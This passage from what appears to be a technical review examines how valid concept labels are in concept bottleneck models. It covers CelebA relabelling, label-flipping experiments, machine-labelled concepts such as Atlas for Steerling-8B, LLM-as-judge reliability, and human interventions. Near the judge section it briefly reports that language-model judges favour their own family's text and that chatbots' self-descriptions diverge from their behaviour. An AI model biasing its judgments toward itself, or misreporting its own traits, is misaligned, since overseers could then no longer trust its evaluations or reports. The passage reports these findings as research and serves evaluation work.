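In total, they labelled 60,858 photographs by hand, 30% of the dataset. The number of "present" labels rose from 97,942 to 127,932, so the old and new labels agree on at most 85% of the photographs. Based on the audit's error rates, the rise should have been only about 20,000. More mouths may count as open under the new definition.

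The table shows the concept accuracy of four networks trained on each version.

| Training labels | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0–94.2% | 85.2–86.0% |
| Corrected | 85.3–86.1% | 95.2–95.5% |

If the test photographs are like the rest, someone who applied the new definition perfectly would match at most about 85% of the original labels. The networks trained on the original labels matched 94% of them on faces that were not in their training data, which they could only do by reproducing most of the labelling company's departures from the new definition. Nobody can predict random mistakes, so most of these departures must depend on something visible in the photographs.

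Wu and colleagues also mapped which parts of the face most affected one network's output on average across the test set. With corrected training labels, the map centred on the mouth, but with the original labels it had no clear focus there.

The usual measure of concept accuracy would not have revealed this. The two versions of this network scored 94% and 95%, but they must disagree about at least 9% of the test faces. A developer who corrected only the test labels would see accuracy drop by eight points and might blame the network.

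The corrected labels are also open to dispute. They follow one group's definition, and classifiers produced most of the ones used for training, which may make them easier to learn.

### Flipping labels at random

Relabelling a dataset is expensive, so researchers more often add mistakes to labels they treat as correct. Park and colleagues flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability, trained concept bottleneck models on the resulting labels and scored them against unflipped labels. These are their results for birds.

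| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Task accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The fall in concept accuracy looks mild, but a model that always answered "absent" would score nearly as well. The average ratio of nine "absent" labels to one "present" that Koh and colleagues give suggests about 90%, but very rare attributes can inflate an average over 112 attributes. Their F1 score, which ignores correct "absent" answers, allows a better estimate:

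F1 = 2 × correct "present" answers / (2 × correct "present" answers + errors)

They report an F1 of 0.92 and errors on about 3% of labels, which implies that correct "present" answers make up about 18% of all labels. Roughly one label in five is therefore "present", and always answering "absent" would score about 80%. Bader and colleagues' separate networks, which almost never reported an attribute, scored 79.4%. The layer trained with 40% flips thus scores only about five points higher than one that ignores the photographs.

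Flipped labels do the most damage to rare attributes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have an orange bill. Flipping 10% of the labels removes 10 correct "present" labels and adds 90 false ones, so 90 of the 180 "present" labels are wrong. If 40% are flipped, 360 of the 420 "present" labels are wrong.

Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average. About 23% of concepts were susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on these concepts was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% on the rest. They suggest that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but random flipping changes the labels of clear and ambiguous words at the same rate.

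A simpler explanation is that the network predicts "absent" when uncertain. It would then be right about nearly every attribute a species lacks and wrong about many that it has. The researchers seem to have identified susceptible concepts separately for each species, and 23% is close to the share of attributes that a typical species has. This explanation would also account for an accuracy below 50% and for the finding that, in 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the answer were all susceptible.

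Correcting the concepts at test time could not fix these models, because the answer predictor had also learned from flipped labels. Flipping 40% of the labels left "grey back" with almost no weight in predicting Le Conte's sparrow. Even when given the correct values for all 112 concepts, the model named the wrong species for nearly half the birds.

Under joint training, in which the task loss also shapes the concept units, task accuracy hides the damage to the concepts. With 40% of the concept labels flipped, the joint model still classified 50.1% of the birds correctly, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%, far worse than always answering "absent". On the animal pictures, its task accuracy was 81.7% and its concept accuracy 57.4%. Both concept scores are close to 60%, the share of labels left unflipped. A network would score about that if it memorised its training labels, mistakes included,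 and gave each new picture the labels of the most similar training picture.

### When noisy concepts hurt

Koh and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. The input consists of *d* numbers. Each of *k* concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compared an independently trained bottleneck with ordinary regression from input to answer. A model's excess error is how much worse it does than the best possible predictor. With plenty of data,

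excess error of bottleneck / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and σ_Y² = 1, the limit is 0.10 when σ_C² is 0.1, 0.51 when it is 1 and 0.90 when it is 9. A bottleneck therefore helps most when the concepts are few and have little noise. The limit never exceeds 1, so in this setting noisy concepts can remove the bottleneck's advantage but can't make the bottleneck worse than the ordinary model.

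The birds did so much worse because a labelling mistake is a different kind of noise. In the linear model, noise changes the concept itself, and the answer changes with it. But a gull remains a gull when a worker mislabels its bill. Suppose the recorded labels also contain independent mistakes with variance σ_U². An answer predictor that learns from these labels will end up with all its weights multiplied by

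variance of concept / (variance of concept + σ_U²)

This fraction is the reliability of the labels. If it is one half, the weights are half as large as they should be, no matter how much data there is.

Sequential training avoids this problem in the linear case, because the answer predictor learns from predicted concepts, in which random mistakes have largely averaged out. Park and colleagues' results fit this. With 30% of the labels flipped, the sequential model named 47.0% of the birds correctly and the independent model 23.3%, but both failed when 40% were flipped.

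### Remedies

Park and colleagues tried a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. It looks for network weights *w* at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change *ε*:

minimise over *w* the maximum of loss(*w* + *ε*), for all *ε* up to a fixed size

Weights like these should depend less on individual wrong labels. The method raised task accuracy on birds from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% flips, from 23.3% to 28.5% with 30%, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40%. It also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no flips, so it seems to improve the training of these models in general, not just when labels are wrong.

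They also tried correcting the most uncertain concepts first, meaning those with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting ten random concepts raised task accuracy to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%. Adding sharpness-aware training raised it further to 85.1%. With 40% of labels flipped, combining the two methods achieved only 12.4%.

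Correcting the most uncertain concepts first works only if the network's wrong predictions are also uncertain. Randomly flipped labels tend to make predictions uncertain. But a network that has learned a labelling company's habits can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and a person who checks only the uncertain values would miss them.

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the concept loss instead. They point out that even perfect labels can become wrong during training, because developers routinely crop photographs at random. A crop may cut off a bird's orange bill while its label is still "present".

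Their method adapts a technique for training language models on people's preferences between answers. For each concept, the network draws a label at random according to its predicted probability. If the draw matches the recorded label, the network does not change. Otherwise, training shifts its prediction towards the recorded label. The method thus assumes only that the recorded label is better than the drawn one, not that it is right.

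Let *p* be the probability the network assigns to the recorded label. The ordinary loss pushes the network towards that label with strength 1 − *p*, and the new loss does so with average strength (1 − *p*)².

| Probability given to the recorded label | Ordinary push | New push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The new loss protects only partly against wrong labels. It barely reinforces a wrong label that the network already predicts, but when the network assigns high probability to the correct answer, a wrong label still changes the network almost as much as under the ordinary loss. Penaloza and colleagues report that the new loss consistently beat the ordinary one on three datasets, with and without added label errors. The new loss's assumption is doubtful for labels like CelebA's "goatee", where the audit found that more than half of the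 "present" labels were wrong.

### How realistic are random flips?

Random flips are equally likely whether or not an attribute is present, unlike the mistakes in CelebA. By the audit's error rates, about 24% of bald people are labeled as not bald, but only 1% of other people are labeled as bald. About 18% of open mouths are labeled as closed, and about 2% of closed mouths are labeled as open.

Park and colleagues also tried flipping adjacent labels on the list together, and flipping labels within groups such as wing colours. The results were similar, with slightly larger drops in concept accuracy when they flipped many labels. In both patterns, the mistakes still don't depend on what the picture looks like.

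A majority vote over the 30 training photographs of a species would also correct many of the artificial label errors. It would restore the original label 82% of the time when 40% of labels are flipped, and nearly always when 20% are flipped.

These experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary labelling mistakes reduce task accuracy. They also make the problem look easier to detect than it is, because the researchers had unflipped labels to test against. In the mouth experiment, the faulty labels produced a concept accuracy of 94%, and only relabelling the test photographs revealed a problem.

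Even the unflipped labels in the bird experiments are questionable. They are assigned by species, and they match the workers' answers about individual photographs only about 82% of the time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that agreement rises only to 84% for answers the workers marked "definitely", so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

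Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species using only the workers' answers about each photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The workers' answers contain mistakes, so the 37.5% figure is a reference point and not a limit. But the gap suggests that much of the models' accuracy comes from information other than the attributes people reported seeing.

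To find the source, the researchers trained networks that compute each concept score from one small square of the photograph. A simple classifier then tried to name the species from the scores. It was right 72% of the time with an ordinary network's scores, 43% with scores from squares 33 pixels wide, and 16% with scores from squares 9 pixels wide. The ordinary network's concept scores therefore contain a lot of information about the rest of the bird or its surroundings. Adding the task loss when training the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

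Small squares also show where each score comes from. When the network was trained on the species lists, its highest-scoring square was near the correct part of the bird for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. When it was trained on the workers' labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is often enough to identify its species, so the network trained on species lists learned to use the head as evidence about the belly, wings and tail.

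If labels follow the class closely enough, the concept names hardly matter. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested a method that labels a concept "present" only in images of particular classes. When random words replaced the bird attributes, the model matched an ordinary network's accuracy using only one or two words per prediction, because learning each "concept" was nearly the same as learning a species. When the researchers instead labelled every word across all images, accuracy dropped substantially for both random words and real attributes.

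### Robots with known concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) count 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, 72 of which use the bird dataset. Real photographs make it hard to tell whether a concept model fails because of its design or its labels. To separate the two causes, the researchers generated pictures of two invented types of robot, Glorps and Drents. They chose the rule that links body parts to type, so they knew the right value of every concept.

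An ordinary network correctly identified the type of 88% of the robots. The table shows how the basic concept bottleneck model did before and after the researchers replaced all its uncertain predictions with the true values.

| Concepts and labels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule, correctly labelled | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| The concepts people would list from a limited sample, correctly labelled | 77.6% | 85.7% |
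| The same list, labelled by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words | 71.9% | 53.6% |

In the second row, the sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and the concept list had no entry for the other four. About 40% of the test robots had one of those four shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was correct for 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. All the labels were correct, but they did not fully cover the shape of the foot. Messick's term "construct underrepresentation" fits this failure well.

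In the third row, giving the model true information made it less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues investigated by rounding the model's own predictions to 0 or 1, which left its yes-or-no answers unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The answer predictor must have relied on the exact decimals, such as whether a value was 0.62 or 0.71. Those decimals contained information about the robot beyond the named concept, and any correction erases that information.

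The researchers also compared two imperfect correctors, a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, while the language model did no better than chance on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correction. On the first two concept lists, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the results switched too. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful a source of labels or corrections will be.

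### Swapping parts between models

If several models all have a unit for "orange bill", the concept predictor from one should work with the answer predictor from another. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* by training five bird models from different random starting points and swapping these parts between them. Average species accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.7% to 70.2%.

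They also trained models to classify simple coloured shapes into five classes, and varied λ, the weight of the concept loss in joint training. With λ = 1, swapping did not reduce accuracy. With λ = 0.01, the original models still classified 99.6% of the pictures correctly, but the swapped models classified only 20.5% correctly, about the same as guessing. Concept accuracy was 51.6%. Each model had learned its own way of encoding information in units that were supposed to represent the same colours and shapes.

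Training one concept predictor with several answer predictors at once makes a private code less useful. At λ = 0.1, accuracy after swapping rose from 26.1% to 48.6% with this training, but about half of the pictures were still misclassified.

Swapping parts between networks can detect when a network encodes a concept in its own way, but not when all the networks have learned the same mistake. Five networks that learned "high cheekbones" from the same labels might all respond to smiles, so their parts would be interchangeable. The good result on birds is also unsurprising, because all five models learned the same species lists.

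The five concept predictors can still differ on individual photographs. For one groove-billed ani, a black bird, all five predicted black wings, but their probabilities for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. A developer with time to check only a few labels could start with the leg colours of birds like this one.

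## Are labels written by language models more valid?

Developers can save human labour by having a language model name the concepts and having the same model or another one decide which examples have them. This avoids relying on hurried crowd workers and lets developers label far more examples than people could. The labels still have to measure what their names describe, and most of the evidence from human evaluators so far is about the names rather than the labels.

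### Names from GPT-3, scores from CLIP

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, an early system of this kind. The language model GPT-3 generated 500 sentences describing each class of picture. A smaller model cut these into short phrases, such as "black-and-white striped fur" for a badger. A selection procedure then kept 50 phrases per class, favouring varied phrases that matched pictures of one class and few others. CLIP scored how well each phrase fitted each picture, and a linear layer predicted the class from these scores. "Label-free" concept bottleneck models, from about the same time, instead train a concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores.

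Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on eleven datasets with Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw a phrase with ten pictures and two unrelated controls, and selected the pictures that the phrase described. When the ten pictures showed the class GPT-3 wrote the phrase to describe, workers selected 24.0% of them on average, a measure the researchers call factuality. When the ten were the pictures with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase, workers selected only 14.1% on average, or between one and two pictures, a measure the researchers call groundability.

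Some of this has causes other than the models. A trait that a bird does have may not be visible in every photograph, and two of the datasets have tiny, blurred pictures. The workers were also unreliable. Pairs of workers agreed 69.8% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% expected if each had selected a random fifth of the pictures.

Workers judged the phrases themselves more favourably, marking only 4.8% as not visual and 8.0% as nonsensical. Yang and colleagues conclude that LaBo's concepts are "largely understandable, visual, and factual", though the evidence for "understandable" is stronger than for "factual". Groundability was higher, at 22.5%, when the researchers chose phrases at random than when they used their selection procedure. That procedure favoured phrases whose CLIP scores separated the classes well, and these tended to be specific phrases that CLIP matched poorly to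 pictures.

### Model labels beside human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three models with existing labels. The models were CLIP; Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever matches a phrase; and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about pictures. Precision is the share of a model's answers that match the existing labels, and recall is the share of the existing labels that the model reproduces.

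| Precision / recall | Computer-drawn shapes | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which normally give "present" and "absent" equal weight. If they do here, a model that always answered "absent" for a yes-or-no concept would have a recall of 0.50, so the CelebA results are poor. But CelebA's labels contain many errors, and the comparison cannot show which label is wrong when the two disagree.

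The excellent results on birds are suspicious. The labels are compared with the species lists, which often differ from what people see in a single photograph, so labels based only on the photograph should often differ from the lists too. But the prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 gave the species before the question about each attribute. Debole and colleagues modelled this prompt on the method that uses Grounding DINO, so that method may also have supplied the species. A model given the species can answer from general information about the bird instead of the photograph, which produces a class-level label.

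In CelebA, the class to predict was the person's sex. Debole and colleagues measured leakage, which is how much better a model's concept values predict sex than the human labels do, starting with the concepts least related to sex. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's labels and 0.41 for the one trained on human labels. One likely cause is that they told LLaVA-Phi3 the person's sex before asking it about a goatee or lipstick.

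Only the pictures of shapes have labels that are certainly right, because a program drew them. All three models did badly on these pictures, partly because such pictures are unusual and partly because of the concept names. The names include eight sizes, such as "small", "slightly big" and "enormous", which nobody could apply to a single picture without having seen the full range.

These models are small or old, and current ones recognise much more. A better model still couldn't determine how big "slightly big" is, and its answers to leading prompts would be more fluent.

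### How Atlas labelled 1.5 trillion tokens

Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer from Guide Labs, relies on machine labels on a much larger scale. Only 33,732 of its concepts have names, and the model forms the others itself during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Atlas, the system that produced the names and labels:

1. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, into 44 million passages. Most are about 150 to 256 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
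2. Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each passage 10 to 15 tags in its own words. For a passage in which cartoon characters go fishing for Pokémon, these included "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques". The passages received about 14 million different tags in all.
3. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall together. Mistral rated how well each cluster's tags belonged together, and Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 clusters.
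4. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts were left. Guide Labs added short fixed lists of tones, demographic references and eight categories relevant to alignment.
5. A passage inherited a concept if one of its tags belonged to that concept's cluster. Guide Labs trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of these passages. The annotator then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

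These labels are better in some ways than those in the image datasets. Each passage is labeled individually, and its words help cause its labels, as Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires. Every concept also has a written description, which CelebA's attributes lack. But Mistral wrote the descriptions after tagging the passages. A passage is labeled "missing pets" because one of its tags ended up in a certain cluster, and the description played no part.

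The labels are also positive-only. They record which concepts Atlas found in a passage, so a missing label may mean that the concept is absent or that Atlas missed it. Guide Labs allowed for this when it trained the annotator, but the concept loss it gives for Steerling treats every unlabelled concept as absent. The annotator also caps the number of concepts per passage, so if a passage contains more than that, training will push some correct predictions towards zero.

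Steerling has a concept value for each token, while the labels apply to whole passages. To compare them, the loss takes the values *k*₁ to *k*ₙ at the tokens that the model is learning to fill in, and calculates the probability *p* that the concept occurs in the passage:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *k*ₙ)

A *p* of 0.87 can come from one token with a value of 0.87 or from a hundred tokens with a value of 0.02 each, so the labels do not determine what value any single token should have.

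### A pass mark of two out of five

To check the labels, Guide Labs used a language model as a judge to rate how strongly each concept was present in its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). A rating of 2 or more counted as success.

| What the judge rated | Ratings | Average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's original tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% of tags |
| Concepts inherited from those tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% of concepts |
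| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% of passages |

Guide Labs set an "intentionally permissive" pass mark so that Atlas would miss as little as possible. That aim is sensible for the original tags, which later steps could filter, but harder to defend for the final labels. Under the judge's instructions, a score of 2 passes and means a minimal connection or "only surface-level mention", while a 1 fails and covers text that "merely uses related vocabulary".

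The last row of the table uses an even more lenient criterion, because the 95.5% is based on each passage's average rating. A passage with three concepts rated 1, 1 and 4 averages 2 and passes, although the judge found two of the three concepts absent. The average rating of 2.94 is more informative, and it is just under 3 ("moderately present") and well below the ratings of the earlier labels. The annotator's labels matter most, because the annotator labelled the text on which Steerling trained.

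The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1, the same model that had written the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts. People also rated the tags and inherited concepts of 50 passages. Their ratings followed the judge's but were about 0.4 points higher, so Guide Labs considers the judge's figures conservative. Passages have about four inherited concepts on average, so the sample covers about 200 labels, out of a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The reported ratings of the annotator's own predictions come only from the judge.

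### Nine people and a hundred word lists

Guide Labs recognised that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and then approve of it. It therefore ran a study with people, based on lists of words that are unusually common in the passages with a given concept. For a word *w* and a concept *c*,

lift = share of passages with *c* that contain *w* / share of all passages that contain *w*

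In the first phase, nine annotators saw the word lists for 100 concepts from all the main subject areas, but not Atlas's names for them. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They rated the list recognisable (4 or 5) in 55% of their 303 responses, borderline (3) in 27% and incoherent (1 or 2) in 17%.

The annotators agreed only moderately. The intraclass correlation of a single rating was 0.43. Each concept typically had three ratings, and the average of three has a reliability of about 0.69 by the Spearman-Brown formula. For 53% of the concepts, all annotators agreed on whether the list was coherent. Some disagreement is natural because many concepts come from technical fields that not every annotator knew.

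In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Some names were distractors that belonged to other concepts.

| Name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Names that other annotators wrote in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

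Atlas's names also received a 4 or 5 more often than the human names (79% versus 63%). In a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and concepts, the odds of a higher rating were 2.4 times as high for Atlas's names (plausible range 1.2 to 4.0). Guide Labs calculates that 20 fully rated concepts would be enough to detect a difference of this size more than 99% of the time.

This is good evidence that Mistral names word lists at least as well as these annotators do. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since Mistral had seen 50 to 100 of each cluster's tags while the annotators had only the words. The pass mark may also be too low, because the distractors, which were wrong by design, averaged more than 2 out of 5, though on a different scale.

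The study provides little evidence about whether Atlas labels passages correctly. Suppose only 30% of the passages labelled "missing pets" are about missing pets, and the rest are advertisements for vets. The word "lost" appears in 40% of the real cases and in 0.1% of all other passages. It then appears in 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 12%, of the labelled passages, which gives it a lift of about 120. Perfect labels would give a lift of 400, but the lower figure is still high enough to put "lost" on the list. Annotators would recognise the concept and approve of its name, even though 70% of the labels were wrong.

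Guide Labs acknowledges that its raters compared concept names with word lists, not with the source documents, and that the study does not certify individual concepts. It recommends further subject-specific checks for particular uses. Such a check could follow the design of the study's second phase, using passages instead of word lists. If people read 400 passages, each shown with its assigned concept and some distractors, they could estimate the share of correct labels to within about five percentage points.

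### Reliable judges with a shared bias

Until someone does this, the main evidence for the passage labels is the judge's ratings. The judge ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model output its most probable answer, so it would give nearly the same ratings if Guide Labs repeated the check. The ratings are therefore highly reliable, but that isn't evidence that they are right.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured reliability and validity separately in 21 models, including leading models from early 2026. The models judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased model would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was consistent when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of at least 0.95, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Most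 of the newer models had much less of this bias.

The percentages also overstated how well the judges agreed with people. On one set of comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for such gaps, cannot fully explain this one, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The percentage leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. The ranking of the judges also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on this set and twentieth on another with objectively correct answers. A judge that works well for comparing chatbots still needs testing before anyone uses it to check concept labels.

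Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count AI agents' false assertions. The study's judge instead counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when the researchers scored their labels the same way, because the question itself caused it. A similar ambiguity affects Atlas. A leaflet on how to recognise fraud mentions fraud, but whether it should be labelled "fraud" depends on what the label is for.

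Models can also share a bias unrelated to the question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared chatbots' descriptions of their own traits with ratings of their behaviour. Language models' ratings agreed with the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. For wordiness, the models' ratings correlated 0.87 with text length, while people's ratings correlated only 0.44. Campbell and Fiske's warning about measures that use similar methods applies here.

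Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that language models used as judges favour text from their own model family and often apply their own understanding of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. They add that models used as annotators tend to agree with one another more than people do. On contested subjects such as hate speech, this can hide disagreement that users of the labels need to know about.

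An invented example shows how much a shared bias could inflate the success rate of a system like Atlas. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong because the model that wrote them associates any talk of vets and leashes with missing pets. An independent judge passes 98% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones, so the measured success rate is 72%, close to the 70% of labels that are actually correct. A judge with the same association also passes 98% of the correct labels but passes 80% of the wrong ones, which raises the measured rate to 93%. Nobody knows how much this kind of bias affects Mistral's ratings of its own work, but a success rate of 98% does not rule it out.

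### Adding a few hundred human labels

Developers can label some pictures by hand and use a model to help label the rest. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP and human labels for about 340 pictures. To label a new picture, the method uses the human labels of the pictures that CLIP represents as most similar, and it estimates how uncertain the result is. The table gives concept scores (F1, averaged over "present" and "absent") measured against the datasets' own labels.

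| Dataset | Best of three methods using only model labels | CLIP with about 340 human-labelled pictures | Ordinary bottleneck with all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The gain on the shapes is real, because the correct labels are known. Examples probably help there because a few hundred labelled pictures show how big "slightly big" is. On skin lesions, the methods without human labels were about as accurate as guessing. But the "concepts" in that dataset are seven diagnoses, so the result may not extend to the signs a dermatologist uses to make a diagnosis.

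Debole and colleagues scored the method on CelebA against the labelling company's labels, so the improvement there may only mean that the method reproduces the company's habits better. But with only 340 pictures to label, a developer has time to write a definition first, have several people apply it to every picture and look into their disagreements.

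## Can people oversee a model through its concepts?

An overseer reads a model's concept values to decide whether to trust its answer, correct it or stop using the model. When she reads "bald: 0.94" beside a photograph, she relies on four assumptions, any of which can be false: that the annotators understood the word as she does, that their labels match that understanding, that the unit the network learned from such labels measures the same thing, and that the model's decision depends on that unit.

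| Link | How it could break for "bald" | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Her meaning of the word → the annotators' meaning | She means no hair on top, but they also counted very short hair. | A written definition, which she and the annotators apply to the same faces |
| The annotators' meaning → the recorded label | A tired annotator ticks the wrong box. | Labelling the same faces again |
| The recorded label → the unit | The network learns to detect old age. | Concept accuracy |
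| The unit → the model's decision | The decision depends on other units, or on information hidden in the decimals. | Changing the unit's value and seeing what happens to the answer |

Concept accuracy tests only the link from label to unit, and only for examples like those in the held-out set. Task accuracy tests none of the links, and it can be high even when all of them are broken.

### A perfect "bald" unit

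Of the 500 "bald" labels that Wu and colleagues checked in CelebA, 217 were wrong. A unit that reproduced CelebA's labels perfectly would have a concept accuracy of 100% but be right about only 57% of the faces it called bald. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is between 52% and 61%. The figure also depends on the definition of "bald", since an overseer who counts very short hair as bald might accept more of the labels than the auditors did.

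Suppose an auditor uses this unit to find out whether a separate hiring system discriminates against bald applicants. The system invites 50% of applicants with hair and 20% of bald applicants to an interview. Among the people the unit calls bald, the auditor will find an invitation rate of

0.57 × 20% + 0.43 × 50% = 33%

and among everyone else, almost exactly 50%. She will report a gap of 17 points when the real gap is 30. Nothing in the concept layer's published figures would warn her, because the unit does exactly what its developers trained it to do.

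### When people supply the corrections

Most of the evidence that interventions protect against such errors comes from experiments without people. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025), task accuracy on bird and face datasets approached 100% as simulated corrections replaced more of the concepts. In the "human intervention" section of *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program added the top concept for the correct class to the model's description of a picture. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong, but the program needed the correct class to choose which concept to add.

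Even corrections taken straight from the labels can introduce errors. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used each bird photograph's labels to decide which concept values to adjust. This raised species accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. It fixed 61% of the wrong answers (about 830 photographs) but made 10% of the right answers wrong (about 440). An overseer making these changes could not have told whether she was correcting an answer or making it wrong.

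People are also often unsure, and concept models handle this badly. Collins and colleagues first tested this by having models add up ten handwritten digits in pictures, each a 0 or a 1. To make a digit ambiguous, they blended a 0 with a 1 and gave the concept a value in between. Models trained only on clear digits, with labels of exactly 0 or 1, gained much less from corrections that expressed doubt, even when the doubt was slight. One possible explanation is that the model simply adds up the values a person enters. If she is 70% sure that each of the ten digits is a 1, such a model will answer 7.

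Training on uncertain labels made the models more robust, though too much uncertainty was harmful. When Collins and colleagues trained models with labels for only half of the digits, even certain corrections lowered the accuracy of the concept bottleneck model, and uncertain ones lowered it further. This result may matter more in practice, because few real concept lists cover everything the answer depends on.

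People rarely give their doubts as numbers. The workers who labelled the bird dataset could mark an answer "probably", and someone has to decide what value to enter for that. Collins and colleagues tried several values and found that the choice could change task accuracy greatly. For example, suppose a birdwatcher using the three-concept gull model with the invented weights says that the bill is probably not orange. If the developer takes "probably" to mean 80%, the program enters 0.2 for "orange bill" and the model answers "California gull". If the developer takes it to mean 70%, the program enters 0.3 and the model answers "Heermann's gull".

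Their most realistic test used 89 participants' answers about individual bird photographs. A program chose which concept to correct next. It had access to both the right species and the answer the participant would give, so it always picked the most useful correction available. Some of the participants' answers still turned a correct classification into a wrong one. An overseer without that information should expect to do worse.

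### Dermatologists and blackjack players

None of those participants saw the model's output or decided when to intervene. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people did both. In one, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin lesions, with a concept bottleneck model trained on SkinCon as a second opinion. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model read the cards and suggested moves. Some players had a model that was right 99% of the time, and others had one that was right only 81% of the time because it had learned from cards with a different design for aces and sevens. The doctors and half the players could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's answer change.

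Showing people the concepts made them agree with the model more often but did not make them significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions often increased trust in the model and that this trust was sometimes misplaced. Players who could only read the concepts did about as well as those who could also change them.

People used the sliders less than the design assumes. Only seven of the 12 doctors and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders ever moved one.

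| | Doctors | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
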